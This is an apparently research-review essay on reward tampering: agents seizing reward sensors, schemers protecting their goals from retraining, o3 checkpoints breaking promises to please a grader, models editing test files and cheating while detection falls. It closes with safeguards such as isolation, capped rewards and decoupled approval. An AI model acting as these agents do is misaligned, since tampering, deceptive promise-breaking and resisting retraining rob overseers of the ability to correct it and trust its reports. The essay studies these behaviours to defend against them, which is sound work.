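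Cohen also doubts that designers could build the instruction in directly. He tells Hear This Idea that he knows of no convincing way to turn a sentence like "make the world better" into a program that acts on it, although he doesn't think it impossible. Chatbots do follow written instructions, but developers also train them with rewards. Cohen imagines an assistant that takes remarks like "perfect, that's great" as evidence of success. Its goal may be to satisfy its user or just to hear those words. If it is to hear the words, the assistant could tamper with what its microphone picks up.

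An agent that learns by watching people rather than listening to them, as in inverse reinforcement learning, faces a similar ambiguity about the purpose of their actions. It is meant to conclude that people act for their own good and to avoid terrible harm. But every action it has observed also entered a record of human behaviour into its machine, so that may have been the purpose. Cohen concedes that an agent might find this proximal model less plausible from the start than the one about rewards.

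### Agents that don't treat reward as data

The argument is about agents that reason about where their reward comes from. Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* disputes that common training methods produce agents that aim at reward. Reward may simply strengthen whatever behaviour preceded it, without the agent ever thinking about reward.

Cohen gives two answers in the interview. He first suggests avoiding the word "reward" and considering an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to learn in the first few rounds what each game requires, so it needs to treat some observation, such as the score on the screen, as information about its goal. That observation arrives through a physical channel, which the agent may be able to interfere with. His second answer is that an agent is unlikely to become far better than any person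 at getting reward without trying to get it.

The video games show that some agents must learn their goals as they go, but not that every useful agent must. Cohen accepts that a narrowly trained system may do its task well without reasoning about what it is supposed to achieve. He also thinks part of the disagreement is about wording. He would say that an agent believes reward comes from winning at chess, while a critic would say that it just wants to win, and both predict the same behaviour. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) recommends separating the form of a goal representation from its meaning. This helps here because two agents could both represent their goal as "maximise reward" and mean different things by it.

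Some proposed future systems resemble the agents in the argument. *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* quotes a proposal to take rewards from quantities in the world, such as profit, exam results, health metrics and likes. Each of these can reach the agent only through instruments and records.

An agent might also settle on something between the world and the signal. *Reward button alignment* considers an AI that can see a person press its reward button. The AI reliably sees the press just before it gets the reward, so the learning process would make the press itself seem good to it. The AI would have no reason to rewire the circuit behind the button, since that wouldn't cause a press, but it would count forcing someone to press the button as a success.

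Human evolution seems to offer a counterexample, because it selected people for leaving descendants, yet few people make that their goal. Cohen replies that evolution is slow and can test a trait only on lives that people have led. It hasn't had time to adapt human motives to sperm banks. A learning algorithm with a model of the world can test its agent in imagined situations, including ones where a stand-in for reward no longer works. This is a reason to expect better algorithms to produce agents that follow reward more closely, but it doesn't show that those agents will pursue the reward signal itself.

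### The easy and hard problems of wireheading

The researcher Abram Demski divides wireheading into an easy problem and a hard one. *Stable Pointers to Value II* describes the easy problem as a standard reinforcement learner's incentive to hack whatever supplies its reward. An agent that judges plans by its current utility function solves this problem, just as current-RF optimisation does by judging plans with the current reward function.

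The hard problem arises when the function has to represent what a person wants. The designers then have to define how much the person likes a plan, and the agent can usually manipulate whatever they define. Evaluating plans with the current function doesn't help if that function refers to the person's later approval.

*Stable Pointers to Value II* illustrates the difficulty by describing a system that learns from labelled examples how to build bridges. If its goal depends on what its camera records, it can satisfy the goal by playing itself a video of bridge-building. Designers can show it a television set and label that as a failure, but they can't anticipate every trick of this kind.

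Labelled examples do better when the goal is defined on a model of the world. In Hibbard's proposal, the system learns from the examples which situations in the model count as building a bridge. If its understanding of physics changes, it can relearn the concept from the original examples. But "situations that people labelled as building a bridge" fits those examples at least as well as "building a bridge" does. No further example can separate the two, because people would have to label it as both a success and a failure.

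A reader of the post asks whether this is just ordinary overfitting, as when a system that learned to play the piano in a green room concludes that the room has to be green. Designers can correct that mistake by moving the piano to a blue room, but they can't make a similar change here, because every labelled example has been labelled by someone.

The post suggests asking people to judge the system's hypotheses instead. They might classify imaginary situations in which someone builds a bridge and no one is there to label it, a case that the intended concept includes but the faulty one doesn't. The system would have to explain its model of the world in terms people understand, which is a large problem in itself. It would also have to treat the answers as judgments of its hypotheses rather than as more labels.

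### Swaying the referee

The hard problem arises for the chess agent if the designers let its referee decide what counts as a good game and use her rulings to retrain the scoring program. Suppose she currently approves only of games the agent wins. The agent could bribe her to record every game as a success, although she would still disapprove of the losses. Or it could talk her into approving of every game, perhaps by convincing her that taking part is what matters. Assume that either effort distracts the agent, so it wins 50 per cent of its games instead of 60.

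| What the goal refers to | Honest play | Bribes the referee | Changes her standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins on the board | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Games she approves of when they end | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Successes she records | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |

An agent can tamper with feedback by changing her standards, without causing any false reports. Her rulings are sincere, the sensor works, and the scoring program learns exactly what she tells it. An agent whose present reward function scores wins on the board will refuse to change her standards. If the function scores her approval, the agent will change them, even though it judges the future by its present function and changes only the person that function refers to, not the function itself.

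As long as the agent plays honestly, all three goals predict the same rewards. An agent that counts whatever number arrives as its reward could separate them by experiment, with each test moving its idea of its goal one step closer to its own hardware. If it gains her approval despite losing a game and still gets a 1, it can rule out wins on the board. If it bribes her and gets a 1 for a loss she still disapproves of, it can rule out her approval. Seizing the sensor would let it rule out her records.

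The agent may stop before altering its own code. When an interviewer on Hear This Idea asks why it wouldn't go that far, Cohen answers that once an agent is almost certain of getting the maximum reward, an untried step such as breaking open its computer could do more harm than good.

Cohen considers the hard problem less serious than *Stable Pointers to Value II* suggests. He thinks an agent that really maximised a person's satisfaction would have to make the world fairly good, even if the result wasn't quite what people want. That is plausible if the person's standards stay the same. But the referee becomes fully satisfied while the agent plays worse, because lowering her standards is easier than meeting them.

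Armstrong and colleagues mention a simpler case, an algorithm that is supposed to ask a user for a secret password. Its reward depends indirectly on the user entering the password correctly, so it has an incentive to tell the user the password. The chess agent likewise gains by supplying the verdict it is supposed to ask for.

The designers could define the goal by the referee's standards as they were before the agent met her. Changing her mind would then score only 0.5, and the agent would have no reason to try. But she might also change her mind for good reasons. After studying the games, she might decide that a hard-fought draw deserves some credit, and an agent tied to her old standards would ignore her. The agent has to know which influences on her are legitimate if it is to respect changes like this one without exploiting her to produce others. It can't learn that from her approval,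 because she would approve either way.

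## Whether trained models pursue reward at all

The agents in these arguments come with a formula for what they maximise, but a neural network doesn't. Its behaviour depends on very many adjustable numbers, which training changes until the network scores well. Designers choose the reward function and the learning algorithm, but they can't look up what the finished network wants, or whether it wants anything. If training doesn't give it a desire for reward, taking control of its reward sensor may be of no use to it.

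### What reward does during training

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers reward to completing the task when it can't have both. A chess agent of this kind would rather lose and receive a reward of 1 than win and receive a reward of 0.

Turner's argument is about policy-gradient methods, a common family of algorithms for training neural networks. In the simplest version, the algorithm changes the network's adjustable numbers, θ, after each action by

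change in θ = α × G × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the policy's probability of taking action a in situation s, G is the return that followed, and α is a small step size. The last factor, ∇ log π(a | s), is the direction to move θ to make the action more likely. The higher the return that followed an action, the more the update raises the probability that the network repeats it.

In this formula, reward multiplies the change. The network need not receive the number or represent it. Turner suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater", because "reward" implies something pleasant that the agent must be pursuing.

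In Turner's example, a person presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. At that moment the network is processing trash, cans and arm movements, so the update strengthens the computations involved. The robot may later work out that the button causes the updates. But no update so far has strengthened a tendency to act for the sake of the button, so learning this gives the robot no motive to press it.

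The formula also shows why an agent may never learn to tamper by trial and error. Suppose the chess agent seizes its sensor with probability p and plays honestly otherwise. Seizing earns 1, and honest play earns 0.6 on average. If a single number in the network controls the choice, the average push towards seizing is proportional to

p × (1 − p) × (1 − 0.6)

This is 0.1 at p = 0.5 and 0.0000004 at p = one in a million, which is 250,000 times weaker. An agent with the lower p has only about a 1 per cent chance of trying the seizure even once in 10,000 training games.

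Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm will end up with the policy that earns the most reward. Turner objects that their conditions don't hold in the real world. If they held for people, everyone would eventually travel across the world to take an extremely rewarding drug. An agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself, so practical agents don't explore that thoroughly.

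Turner argues that training selects for everything that accompanies reward as strongly as it selects for reward itself. If the agent gets reward only at a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours reaching red objects as much as it favours getting reward. We therefore can't infer that agents want reward from the fact that training selects for it. However, the argument doesn't show that wanting reward is any less likely than wanting red objects.

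*Two notions of a goal* (2025), a reply to Turner, distinguishes the states an agent tries to bring about from the measure of success by which it learned to pursue them. Reward can be that measure without being one of those states. An agent whose training ends before deployment only pursues the states, but one that keeps learning is also still trained by the measure, so it has a practical interest in its reward signal whatever its goals are.

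### Pressing the button and holding it down

Suppose a chess agent has learned to want to win and is still being trained. It finds that it can press its own reward button. By the update formula, the reward would strengthen its decision to press, so it would press more often and eventually neglect chess. That would be a loss by its current goal, so it leaves the button alone, for the same reason that the realistic agent refuses "return 1". Turner argues that most goals would lead an intelligent agent to this conclusion, and that the same reasoning explains why most people don't seek out direct stimulation of their reward circuitry.

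Tampering would then be a failure because of what the signal does to the agent.

The same fact can be a reason to tamper. In a footnote to the essay, Turner's collaborator Quintin Pope says the AI would probably want control over the button, if only to prevent changes to its values that it wouldn't endorse. Pope calls this power-seeking rather than reward-seeking. Suppose the operators plan to retrain the chess agent to go easy on beginners, which would cut its win rate from 60 to 30 per cent. Seizing the sensor would block the retraining, but holding it distracts the agent, as before, so it would win 50 per cent. Seizing the sensor would lower the agent's win rate if no retraining were planned, but here it raises the expected rate from 30 to 50 per cent, so tampering succeeds for an agent that attaches no value to reward.

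The effect of tampering on training depends on how the agent sets the reward signal. If reward arrives only after a button press, training makes the agent more likely to press the button. But if the reward is the same whatever the agent does, the updates cancel out on average, because the probabilities of all actions must add up to 1 and so can't all rise together. An agent that holds the sensor at a constant value therefore more or less stops its own training, apart from some random drift.

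For this purpose a constant 0 works as well as a constant 1, but an agent that wanted reward would accept only a 1. A sensor stuck at 0 would therefore be good evidence that the agent was protecting something other than its score, whereas a 1 would be consistent with either motive.

Turner argues that reward won't be the main aim of generally intelligent reinforcement learners unless something specific in training makes it so. Turner does expect them to have some weaker, secondary interest in reward, and accepts that AIXI values reward by definition and that some people care about it for its own sake.

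### The case for reward-seekers

Turner's account depends on the order in which an agent learns things. The robot has to care about trash before it understands the button, and Turner advises designers to keep the button out of reach until the agent can foresee what pressing it would do.

Language models, by contrast, first learn to predict enormous amounts of human text, including explanations of exams, software tests and reinforcement learning. So when a model starts reinforcement learning on coding tasks, it can already produce a thought such as "the tests probably check for this". If the thought helps the model score, the update strengthens that thought. Turner writes in his essay that he had not yet analysed this case. He also concedes that varied training might favour thoughts about reward, since they could help with both solving mazes and writing sonnets, while thoughts about mazes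 help only with mazes.

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) build a more general argument on this kind of selection in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*. They treat a model's behaviour as the combined result of many "cognitive patterns", computations that make some actions more likely. A pattern gains influence if the behaviour it causes leads training to strengthen it. To estimate how much influence a motive will gain, they consider how a model with that motive would behave in training and how much that behaviour would strengthen the motive's later influence.

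Their example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests passed plus a score from a reward model. If, for illustration, 4 of 100 tests mistakenly require a wrong answer, a model that pursues correct code passes 96 and one that pursues reward passes all 100. Training favours the model that pursues reward, even though the developers wanted the other one.

According to Mallen and Shlegeris, three kinds of motive could lead a model to earn the maximum reward in such a setting. A reward-seeker wants the reward itself. A schemer wants something else, such as long-term power, and earns reward because it can get what it wants only by surviving training with its influence intact. They call the third a kludge, a patchwork of narrower motives that happen to add up to the right behaviour, passing the tests where there are tests and pleasing the reward model where there is one.

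Turner expects something close to this patchwork of narrow motives. Mallen and Shlegeris object that the patchwork does badly on unfamiliar tasks, because none of its motives fit them. If the model nevertheless knows what would score well on such a task, training will strengthen the more general motive each time. But they also point out that developers may use only a few kinds of reward function, in which case one narrow motive for each could be enough.

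Developers can often correct a mistaken goal by finding situations where pursuing it doesn't earn reward. If an agent has learned to run to the right because the coins were always there, they can put a coin on the left. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) points out that this may not work if the model's goal is to please the grader, the process that scores its outputs. A model that correctly predicts the grader's verdict gets a high reward wherever the developers put the coin. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that reward-seeking is a simple goal that needs no extra reasoning about how reward serves some further purpose.

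These are reasons to take reward-seekers seriously, but they aren't enough to predict that training will produce them. Mallen and Shlegeris themselves note that current models don't earn the maximum reward. Many finish training without ever trying tricks that would have earned more reward, so what they learned from human text still shapes much of their behaviour. Simplicity and speed may favour reward-seekers, but there are far more possible long-term goals that would lead to scheming.

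Their model also distinguishes between kinds of tampering. Suppose an AI wants the reward number in the developers' log files to be high. Training reinforces this motive if the AI can raise the number only by passing tests, but not if it edits only the log, because that doesn't increase the reward used for training. Selection can therefore favour the motive while the AI has no access to the log, and the tampering appears only once it gains access.

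*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026) acknowledges that the model leaves out how an AI's own reflection might change its motives. This omission is serious in a dispute with Turner, whose agent refuses to press the button because it has thought about how doing so would affect the agent itself. Selection explains which motives training strengthens, but a sufficiently reflective agent might interfere with that process before it is finished.

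### Reward as an end or as a means

A model can seek reward as an end or as a means. Similarly, an employee may want a manager's praise for its own sake or because it leads to promotion, and both motives lead to the same behavior on an ordinary working day.

They differ when more reward now means less influence later. Mallen and Shlegeris describe "honest tests", in which developers credibly offer a model a high reward for doing something harmful or unproductive. A model that wants only the current reward accepts, even if it knows that the developers will then try to train the tendency away. A model that wants influence after training declines, to keep its motives hidden. The table applies this to three chess agents.

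| What the agent wants | Ordinary training game | Reward offered for a harmful act | Seizing the sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real wins | Plays to win | Declines unless the act helps it win | Fails, unless it prevents retraining that would cost more wins |
| Reward for the current game | Plays to win | Accepts | Succeeds if the reward arrives before anyone steps in |
| Influence after training | Plays to win | Declines | Succeeds only if it increases that influence |

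All three agents behave the same way in the first column, and the first and third also behave the same way in the second. An honest test can therefore expose an agent that wants immediate reward, but passing it doesn't prove that an agent has good intentions.

A model can also value reward as an end in more than one way. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward?* (2026) contrasts a model that wants reward only for the current training episode with one that wants it for a wider "self", such as all the models that share its weights. The second model seeks reward but behaves like a schemer, and it might also decline the offer because accepting could reduce the reward of its later copies.

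One motive may also turn into another. Mallen and Shlegeris suggest that if a schemer only ever has to earn reward in training, it might gradually lose the rest of its motivation, because training never exercises it. The schemer would then pursue reward for its own sake rather than as a means to another goal.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research looked for a way to measure reward-seeking without reading a model's motives. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. If a model seeks reward in this sense, changing those beliefs should change its behaviour.

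The simplest method would be to state the grader's preference in the prompt, but capable models may detect that this is a test. In one of the researchers' examples, GPT-5.5 treated a stated conflict between grader and user as a trap and did what the user wanted. This response could reflect loyalty to the user or a prediction that the real grader rewards loyalty.

The researchers therefore changed the model's beliefs by training it further on documents written by a language model, such as news articles, style guides and academic papers. The documents are set in a world where the grader prefers one thing and somebody else prefers the opposite, with about 4,600 documents on each side's preference. They never describe an AI acting on these preferences, because the model being trained might then simply imitate it.

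Giving the model a belief about the grader alone didn't work. A model that had read that one authority liked a certain coding style tended to assume that the others liked it too, so a change in style could have been an attempt to please anyone. For this reason the documents always set two authorities against each other, and the researchers trained two copies of each model on opposite versions. Suppose f is a feature of the code. In one copy's documents, the grader G wants f and the developer D wants its opposite, ¬f. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are the other way round. The measure is

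gap = rate of f given (G wants f, D wants ¬f) − rate of f given (G wants ¬f, D wants f)

A positive gap means the model follows the grader. The gap would be zero if the model ignored both the grader and the developer, and negative if it followed the developer.

Most of the tests used matters of taste in Python programming, such as whether to build a list with a loop or with a compact expression called a comprehension, whether to put text in single or double quotes, and whether to recover from errors or stop at once. Besides the grader, the authorities were language model users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control that should have little influence on any model, an invented European Union law.

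To check the method, the researchers first trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, to please the grader, the user and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short Python tasks, the measure correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that version, since the original model already favoured the grader. That explanation is plausible, but the check was still only partly successful.

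They then applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They trained 36 separate copies of each checkpoint. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the preference for the grader over each of the other authorities grew from the early to the late checkpoints. The gaps between users, leadership and European law changed comparatively little, so the model had not just become more responsive to whatever it read about authorities. The trend was clear on some sets of tasks and weak or uncertain on others.

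### The broken promise

Quotation marks are harmless, so Højmark and colleagues repeated the experiment to test honesty instead. In one set of documents, the grader rewards completing the task at all costs and OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other set reverses the two. The model then has to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needs to finish its coding task. The table shows how often each checkpoint broke the promise, out of about 300 attempts per condition.

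| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The belief that the grader rewards completion about doubled the odds of a broken promise for the early checkpoint and multiplied them by about 68 for the late one. The effect was also small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one in a second test, where the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies a regulatory report.

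The late checkpoint broke the promise about as often before it had read any of the documents, so teaching it that the grader rewards lying does not explain the 87 per cent. Documents saying that the grader rewards honesty made a much bigger difference. After reading them, the model mostly kept the promise, against the stated wishes of OpenAI's leadership. It did behave honestly, but its honesty depended on what it believed the grader rewarded.

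In some runs the model stated this explicitly. In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalls that leadership treats any broken commitment as a serious failure, reasons that the grader's unit tests would fail if it stayed honest, and decides to make the promise and break it. The researchers chose that transcript as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common such reasoning is. On their tests for reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints reasoned openly about a grader in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 per cent. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the shorter account of the work, describes a late checkpoint that was asked for a random odd number, noticed a stray block of text about a grader that rewards even numbers, and answered 4.

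Finally, the researchers measured two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks in a way that rewarded cheating. Both had learned to get their solutions accepted by editing the test files, which counts here as reward-function tampering. The documents dealt only with coding style. For the model based on gpt-oss-120b, the average gap in favour of the grader's choice between loops and comprehensions was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. For the one based on Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points.

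The first result suggests that learning to cheat can make a model more attentive to its grader in general. The second suggests that a model can learn to rewrite its tests as a habit that happened to be rewarded, without paying much attention to its grader. Kimi's gap may also be small because the documents described OpenAI's graders, which Kimi is less likely to treat as its own.

### What the measure leaves open

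These results count against the idea that reward only ever acts on a model from outside, without the model noticing it. The late o3 checkpoint had beliefs about its grader and acted on them. But the results don't refute Turner's main claim. A reward optimiser would reliably choose getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. The checkpoint that answered 4 made a choice of this kind, but the researchers picked that transcript as an illustration, and one example doesn't show a reliable preference. The promise experiment doesn't separate the task from the reward, because a model that breaks its promise gives up honesty but both finishes the coding task and gets its reward.

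The gap also doesn't show how much a model cares about reward. The model gives up nothing by choosing single quotes over double quotes. If it gives the grader's taste a weight of 0.02 and the user's taste a weight of 0.01, and nothing else is at stake, it will side with the grader every time. A gap of 86 points could therefore come from a weak interest in reward that the model would stop acting on as soon as something important depended on it. The promise experiment is more informative because the model might be expected to value honesty, but it still doesn't measure how much the model values it.

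The measure is designed not to distinguish between pursuing reward as an end and pursuing it as a means. A model that wants the grader's approval for its own sake and a model that wants to get through training unchanged would both adjust when they learn what the grader rewards. This leaves a large gap in the evidence about tampering, because the first model would gain directly from seizing the reward sensor, while the second would gain only if that helped its plans.

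Højmark and colleagues also stress that a model's reward-seeking depends on the setting. A model may reason about graders in coding tasks that resemble its training and ignore them in ordinary conversation. Their evidence comes mostly from short programming tasks, and the upward trend comes from a single training run. The method can also fail in ways that are hard to notice. Models didn't always recall the documents when it mattered. In one published transcript, the late checkpoint recalls the grader's preferences but not leadership's, so it never faces the conflict the experiment was meant to create. A small gap could therefore mean either that a model doesn't seek reward or that it didn't absorb the documents.

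Differences between the documents might also make one authority more persuasive than another, which would distort the size of any single gap. But they can't easily explain why the gap grew between checkpoints given the same documents, so that growth is the most convincing part of the study.

The gap also doesn't show whether a model would take over its reward process if it could. Sensitivity to a grader is necessary for wanting to control it, but not enough, since a person may study what an examiner likes without intending to bribe the examiner.

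### Misunderstood rules

A model can also break a rule because it misread the rule. Hoang (November 2026) describes a model that used a chess engine, a program that calculates strong moves, in all 20 runs. Once the instructions defined "your own ability", it used the engine in none of 5 runs. Five runs are few, but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. If the definition had made no difference, the probability that the five runs without an engine would be exactly the five with the definition is 1 in 53,130.

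The natural reading is that the model counted a program it could run as part of its own ability. If so, it did not regard using the engine as cheating, and its 20 uses of the engine are weak evidence of any desire for reward.

Training can give a model false beliefs about what its developers want. Mallen and Shlegeris consider a well-meaning model that loses reward because it refuses to hard-code the answer that a faulty test expects. Training might teach it to want reward more than good code, or it might leave its good intentions intact but teach it that its developers want hard-coded answers. The two models cheat equally often until the developers convincingly explain what they want, and then only the second stops.

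By that test, the chess player looks like the second kind. But a reward-seeker might also stop if it took the new definition as a sign that someone would now check for engines. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter would have to change what the model believes about the grader without changing the definition, as Højmark and colleagues did with honesty.

Reward may also encourage convenient misreadings. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained the small model gpt-oss-20b to follow a set of written rules, including one against causing harm and one against gaming evaluations, and then rewarded it for breaking the rules. In one experiment it learned to answer harmful requests that were rewritten as mathematics problems. Before 92 per cent of its harmful answers, its reasoning included an argument that the rules didn't apply, for instance because a home-made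 knife was "just a small weapon". A copy that hadn't been trained on the rules, and so had less to explain away, reasoned this way before only 34 per cent of its harmful answers. From the outside, an excuse of this kind can look the same as an honest mistake, and a model that makes either may still profess the rule.

### When visible cheating becomes rarer

METR, which tests new models for dangerous abilities, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. Højmark and colleagues report that METR detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. If models from late 2026 are caught cheating less often, that benefits users, but it is weak evidence about the models' goals.

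Part of the difficulty is that evaluators count only the cheating they notice:

visible cheating = rate of cheating × share of cheating that evaluators detect

Suppose a model cheats in 10 per cent of tasks and evaluators catch 80 per cent of those cases, so they detect cheating in 8 per cent of tasks. If its successor cheats in 12 per cent of tasks but evaluators catch only half of those cases, the detected rate falls to 6 per cent even though actual cheating has increased.

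Khursheed and colleagues found a mild version of this. They trained models on coding environments that rewarded cheating, then evaluated them on tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so a model can pass only by cheating. On one set of these tasks, the training raised the original gpt-oss-20b's cheating rate from 3 to 38 per cent. Models first taught a rule against gaming evaluations also learned to cheat, and automated monitors caught a smaller share of their cheats. Yet these models still cheated less than the original on simple written tasks that looked nothing like the coding environments, so an evaluator who used only the written tasks would have seen an improvement.

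Even if detection were perfect and cheating really had become rare, there could be several explanations. The model may have come to value honest work. It may want reward and have noticed that graders now penalise cheating, or it may want influence later and avoid anything that might get it retrained. Clearer instructions could also have removed a misunderstanding that never had anything to do with reward.

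The late o3 checkpoint shows that a model's behaviour may not reveal its motive. It kept its promise 91 per cent of the time after learning that the grader rewards honesty, but a copy that believed the opposite about its grader kept it 13 per cent of the time. Evaluators who saw only the first result would have missed that the model's honesty depended on its beliefs about the grader.

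## Which safeguards fit which kind of agent

The o3 checkpoint that kept its promise only while it believed the grader rewarded honesty would need different safeguards from a model that values honesty. Safeguards against tampering also depend on what the agent wants. Suppose the operators find that the chess agent's sensor sometimes sticks at 1. If the agent wants the signal, it gains from any weakness in the reward process, so the operators should repair the fault without mentioning it. If the agent wants to win, they can tell it about the fault, and it may report the next time the sensor sticks. An agent that doesn't care about the sensor might still knock it over by accident. If the agent holds the sensor at 1 because it thinks that is the assignment, a sentence of explanation may be enough.

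*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2020) points out that whether a system tampers depends on both its capability and its incentives. Some safeguards remove the opportunity to tamper, while others change what the agent would gain from it.

### Isolating the reward process

Designers can put the scoring program and the sensor out of the agent's reach, or encrypt the messages between them. Everitt and colleagues don't expect this to scale indefinitely, because a sufficiently capable agent may find ways around most defences.

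A barrier is a stronger deterrent to an agent that wants the signal when the agent loses more by failing. With a discount factor of 0.99 per game, honest play is worth 60 to the chess agent and undisturbed tampering is worth 100. If the operators switch it off for good after a failed attempt, it will try only if its chance of success is above 60 per cent. If it loses nothing by failing, any chance above zero is enough. Isolation therefore works best when someone is also watching for attempts, and it becomes weaker as the agent's chance of success rises.

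An agent that judges tampering a failure has no reason to test the barrier. With such an agent, isolation may even do some harm if it hides how the sensor works, because the agent then can't notice faults and report them.

Isolation suits an indifferent agent well, because the main danger is accidental damage. In REALab, where two blocks store the agent's feedback, Uesato and colleagues trained one agent on the true rewards. It had nothing to gain by moving the blocks, but it still disturbed them enough to count as tampering in 6 per cent of episodes.

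A barrier also stops an agent that has misread its task from acting on the mistake, but it doesn't correct the mistake. The agent may think the barrier is part of the puzzle it was asked to solve.

### Shorter horizons and capped rewards

Cohen and colleagues discuss five approaches to preventing tampering: myopia (giving the agent a short horizon), quantilization, risk aversion, imitation learning and inverse reinforcement learning. They have concerns about all five.

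A myopic agent has less reason to find out whether tampering would benefit it, because it has fewer games left in which to use the answer. But myopia doesn't deter an agent that already knows how to tamper and would benefit immediately.

Uesato and colleagues saw this pattern in agents that maximised only the immediate approval of a supervisor. These agents gathered apples as intended until their route brought them close to a block, and then they tampered, but they didn't go out of their way to create opportunities to do so. Myopia may therefore be enough if every opportunity to tamper lies far from the best route through the task. It is less reliable when a single action can do a lot, such as instructing another system that then carries out a long series of steps, including tampering.

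A short horizon can backfire for an agent that wants to win. The realistic agent refuses the "return 1" command because its careless successor would lose later games. If it cares only about the current game, it expects 0.6 wins with or without the command, so it becomes indifferent instead of protecting its goal. It then also has little reason to report a fault that will matter only next week.

Designers could instead cap the total reward the agent values. Suppose the agent will play 100 games and wants to collect 40 points, but places no value on any more. If it wins 60 per cent of its games honestly, it has a better than 99.9 per cent chance of reaching 40. Tampering could raise that chance by less than 0.1 percentage points, so a 1 in 1,000 risk of being switched off before reaching 40 is enough to deter it.

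The cap deters tampering only if it is low enough for honest play to reach almost every time and tampering carries some risk. If tampering is safe, even a tiny improvement over honest play is a reason to tamper. The agent also has no reason to keep playing well once it has its 40 points. The cap has no effect on an agent that doesn't care about the signal.

### Rating one action while taking another

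In ordinary training, an agent takes an action and then receives a score for it. If the action corrupts the score, the agent never gets an honest verdict on tampering. A supervisor could rate each proposed action before the agent takes it, but someone would have to be present at every step. Uesato and colleagues' method, decoupled approval, has a similar effect without the wait:

1. In each situation, the agent's policy picks two actions independently.
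2. The agent takes one of them and sends the other to the supervisor as a query.
3. The supervisor rates the query by how desirable that action would be overall, including its long-term consequences. The action the agent has just taken may corrupt this rating before it arrives.
4. The learning algorithm uses the rating to make the query action more or less likely in future.

Suppose the supervisor rates playing chess at 1 and tampering at 0, and tampering adds 10 to the next rating. An untrained agent does each half the time. In ordinary training, playing earns 1 and tampering earns 0 + 10 = 10, so the agent learns to tamper. With decoupled approval, the agent tampers half the time regardless of which action the supervisor is asked to rate, so both average ratings rise by 5. Playing then averages 6 and tampering averages 5, so the agent learns to play.

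The general result follows from the policy-gradient formula. Let k be the query action in situation s, δ(s, k) the supervisor's honest rating and c the amount that tampering adds. The average update is proportional to

E[(δ(s, k) + c) × ∇ log π(k | s)] = E[δ(s, k) × ∇ log π(k | s)] + E[c] × E[∇ log π(k | s)]

The last factor is zero, because the probabilities of all actions always add up to 1. The corruption therefore drops out on average, even if the supervisor can't recognise tampering. But c can be separated from the rest only if it doesn't depend on which action the query was about.

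Uesato and colleagues tested the method on a task in which the agent collects small apples and then unlocks a door to a large one. The table shows how often each agent tampered and the point value of the apples it really collected. The two approval methods in the table use policy gradients.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards read from the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
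| Rewards read from the blocks, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| True rewards, bypassing the blocks | 6% | 14.8 |
| True rewards, with a penalty for detected tampering | 2% | 14.4 |

Decoupled approval reduced tampering to the level of the agent that had nothing to gain from it. Switching from ordinary rewards to immediate approval produced most of the improvement, and decoupling removed most of the remaining tampering. In the Q-learning versions, decoupling reduced tampering from 26 to 12 per cent.

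The experiment favored approval methods because the ratings came from a network trained on the true rewards. A human supervisor would instead have to foresee the consequences of an action the agent may never take. The agents also needed roughly 100 million steps, far more than people could supervise closely.

Uesato and colleagues consider their assumption about corruption too strong for many real settings. It fails for what they call self-aggrandizing actions, which specifically raise their own ratings. Suppose the chess agent can tamper by persuading the referee to like tampering, which adds 10 to ratings of tampering and nothing to ratings of play. If the agent tampers with probability p, the average rating is 10p for queries about tampering and 1 for queries about playing. Training then strengthens tampering only if p is above 10 per cent. This fits Uesato and colleagues' suspicion that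 the method may still work as long as self-aggrandizing actions are rare.

Decoupled approval is most useful before an agent has learned to want the signal, because it stops training from reinforcing successful tampering. An agent that already wants to see high numbers can still tamper to produce them, at least until training weakens that tendency. The method doesn't make an indifferent agent more careful unless the supervisor gives careless actions low ratings. If an agent has misread its task, low ratings for the wrong actions can correct it.

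### Quantilization and risk aversion

A quantilizer ranks actions that people might plausibly take, keeps the top fraction q and picks one of those at random, rather than looking for the best possible action. It is therefore at most 1/q times as likely as a person to take any given action.

Suppose people would seize the sensor in 1 of every 10,000 chess games, and doing so brings more reward than anything else they would do. With q at 10 per cent, the agent seizes the sensor in 1 game in 1,000, but with q at 0.01 per cent, it does so in every game. Designers who want an agent that plays much better than the people it learned from have to make q small, which removes the protection.

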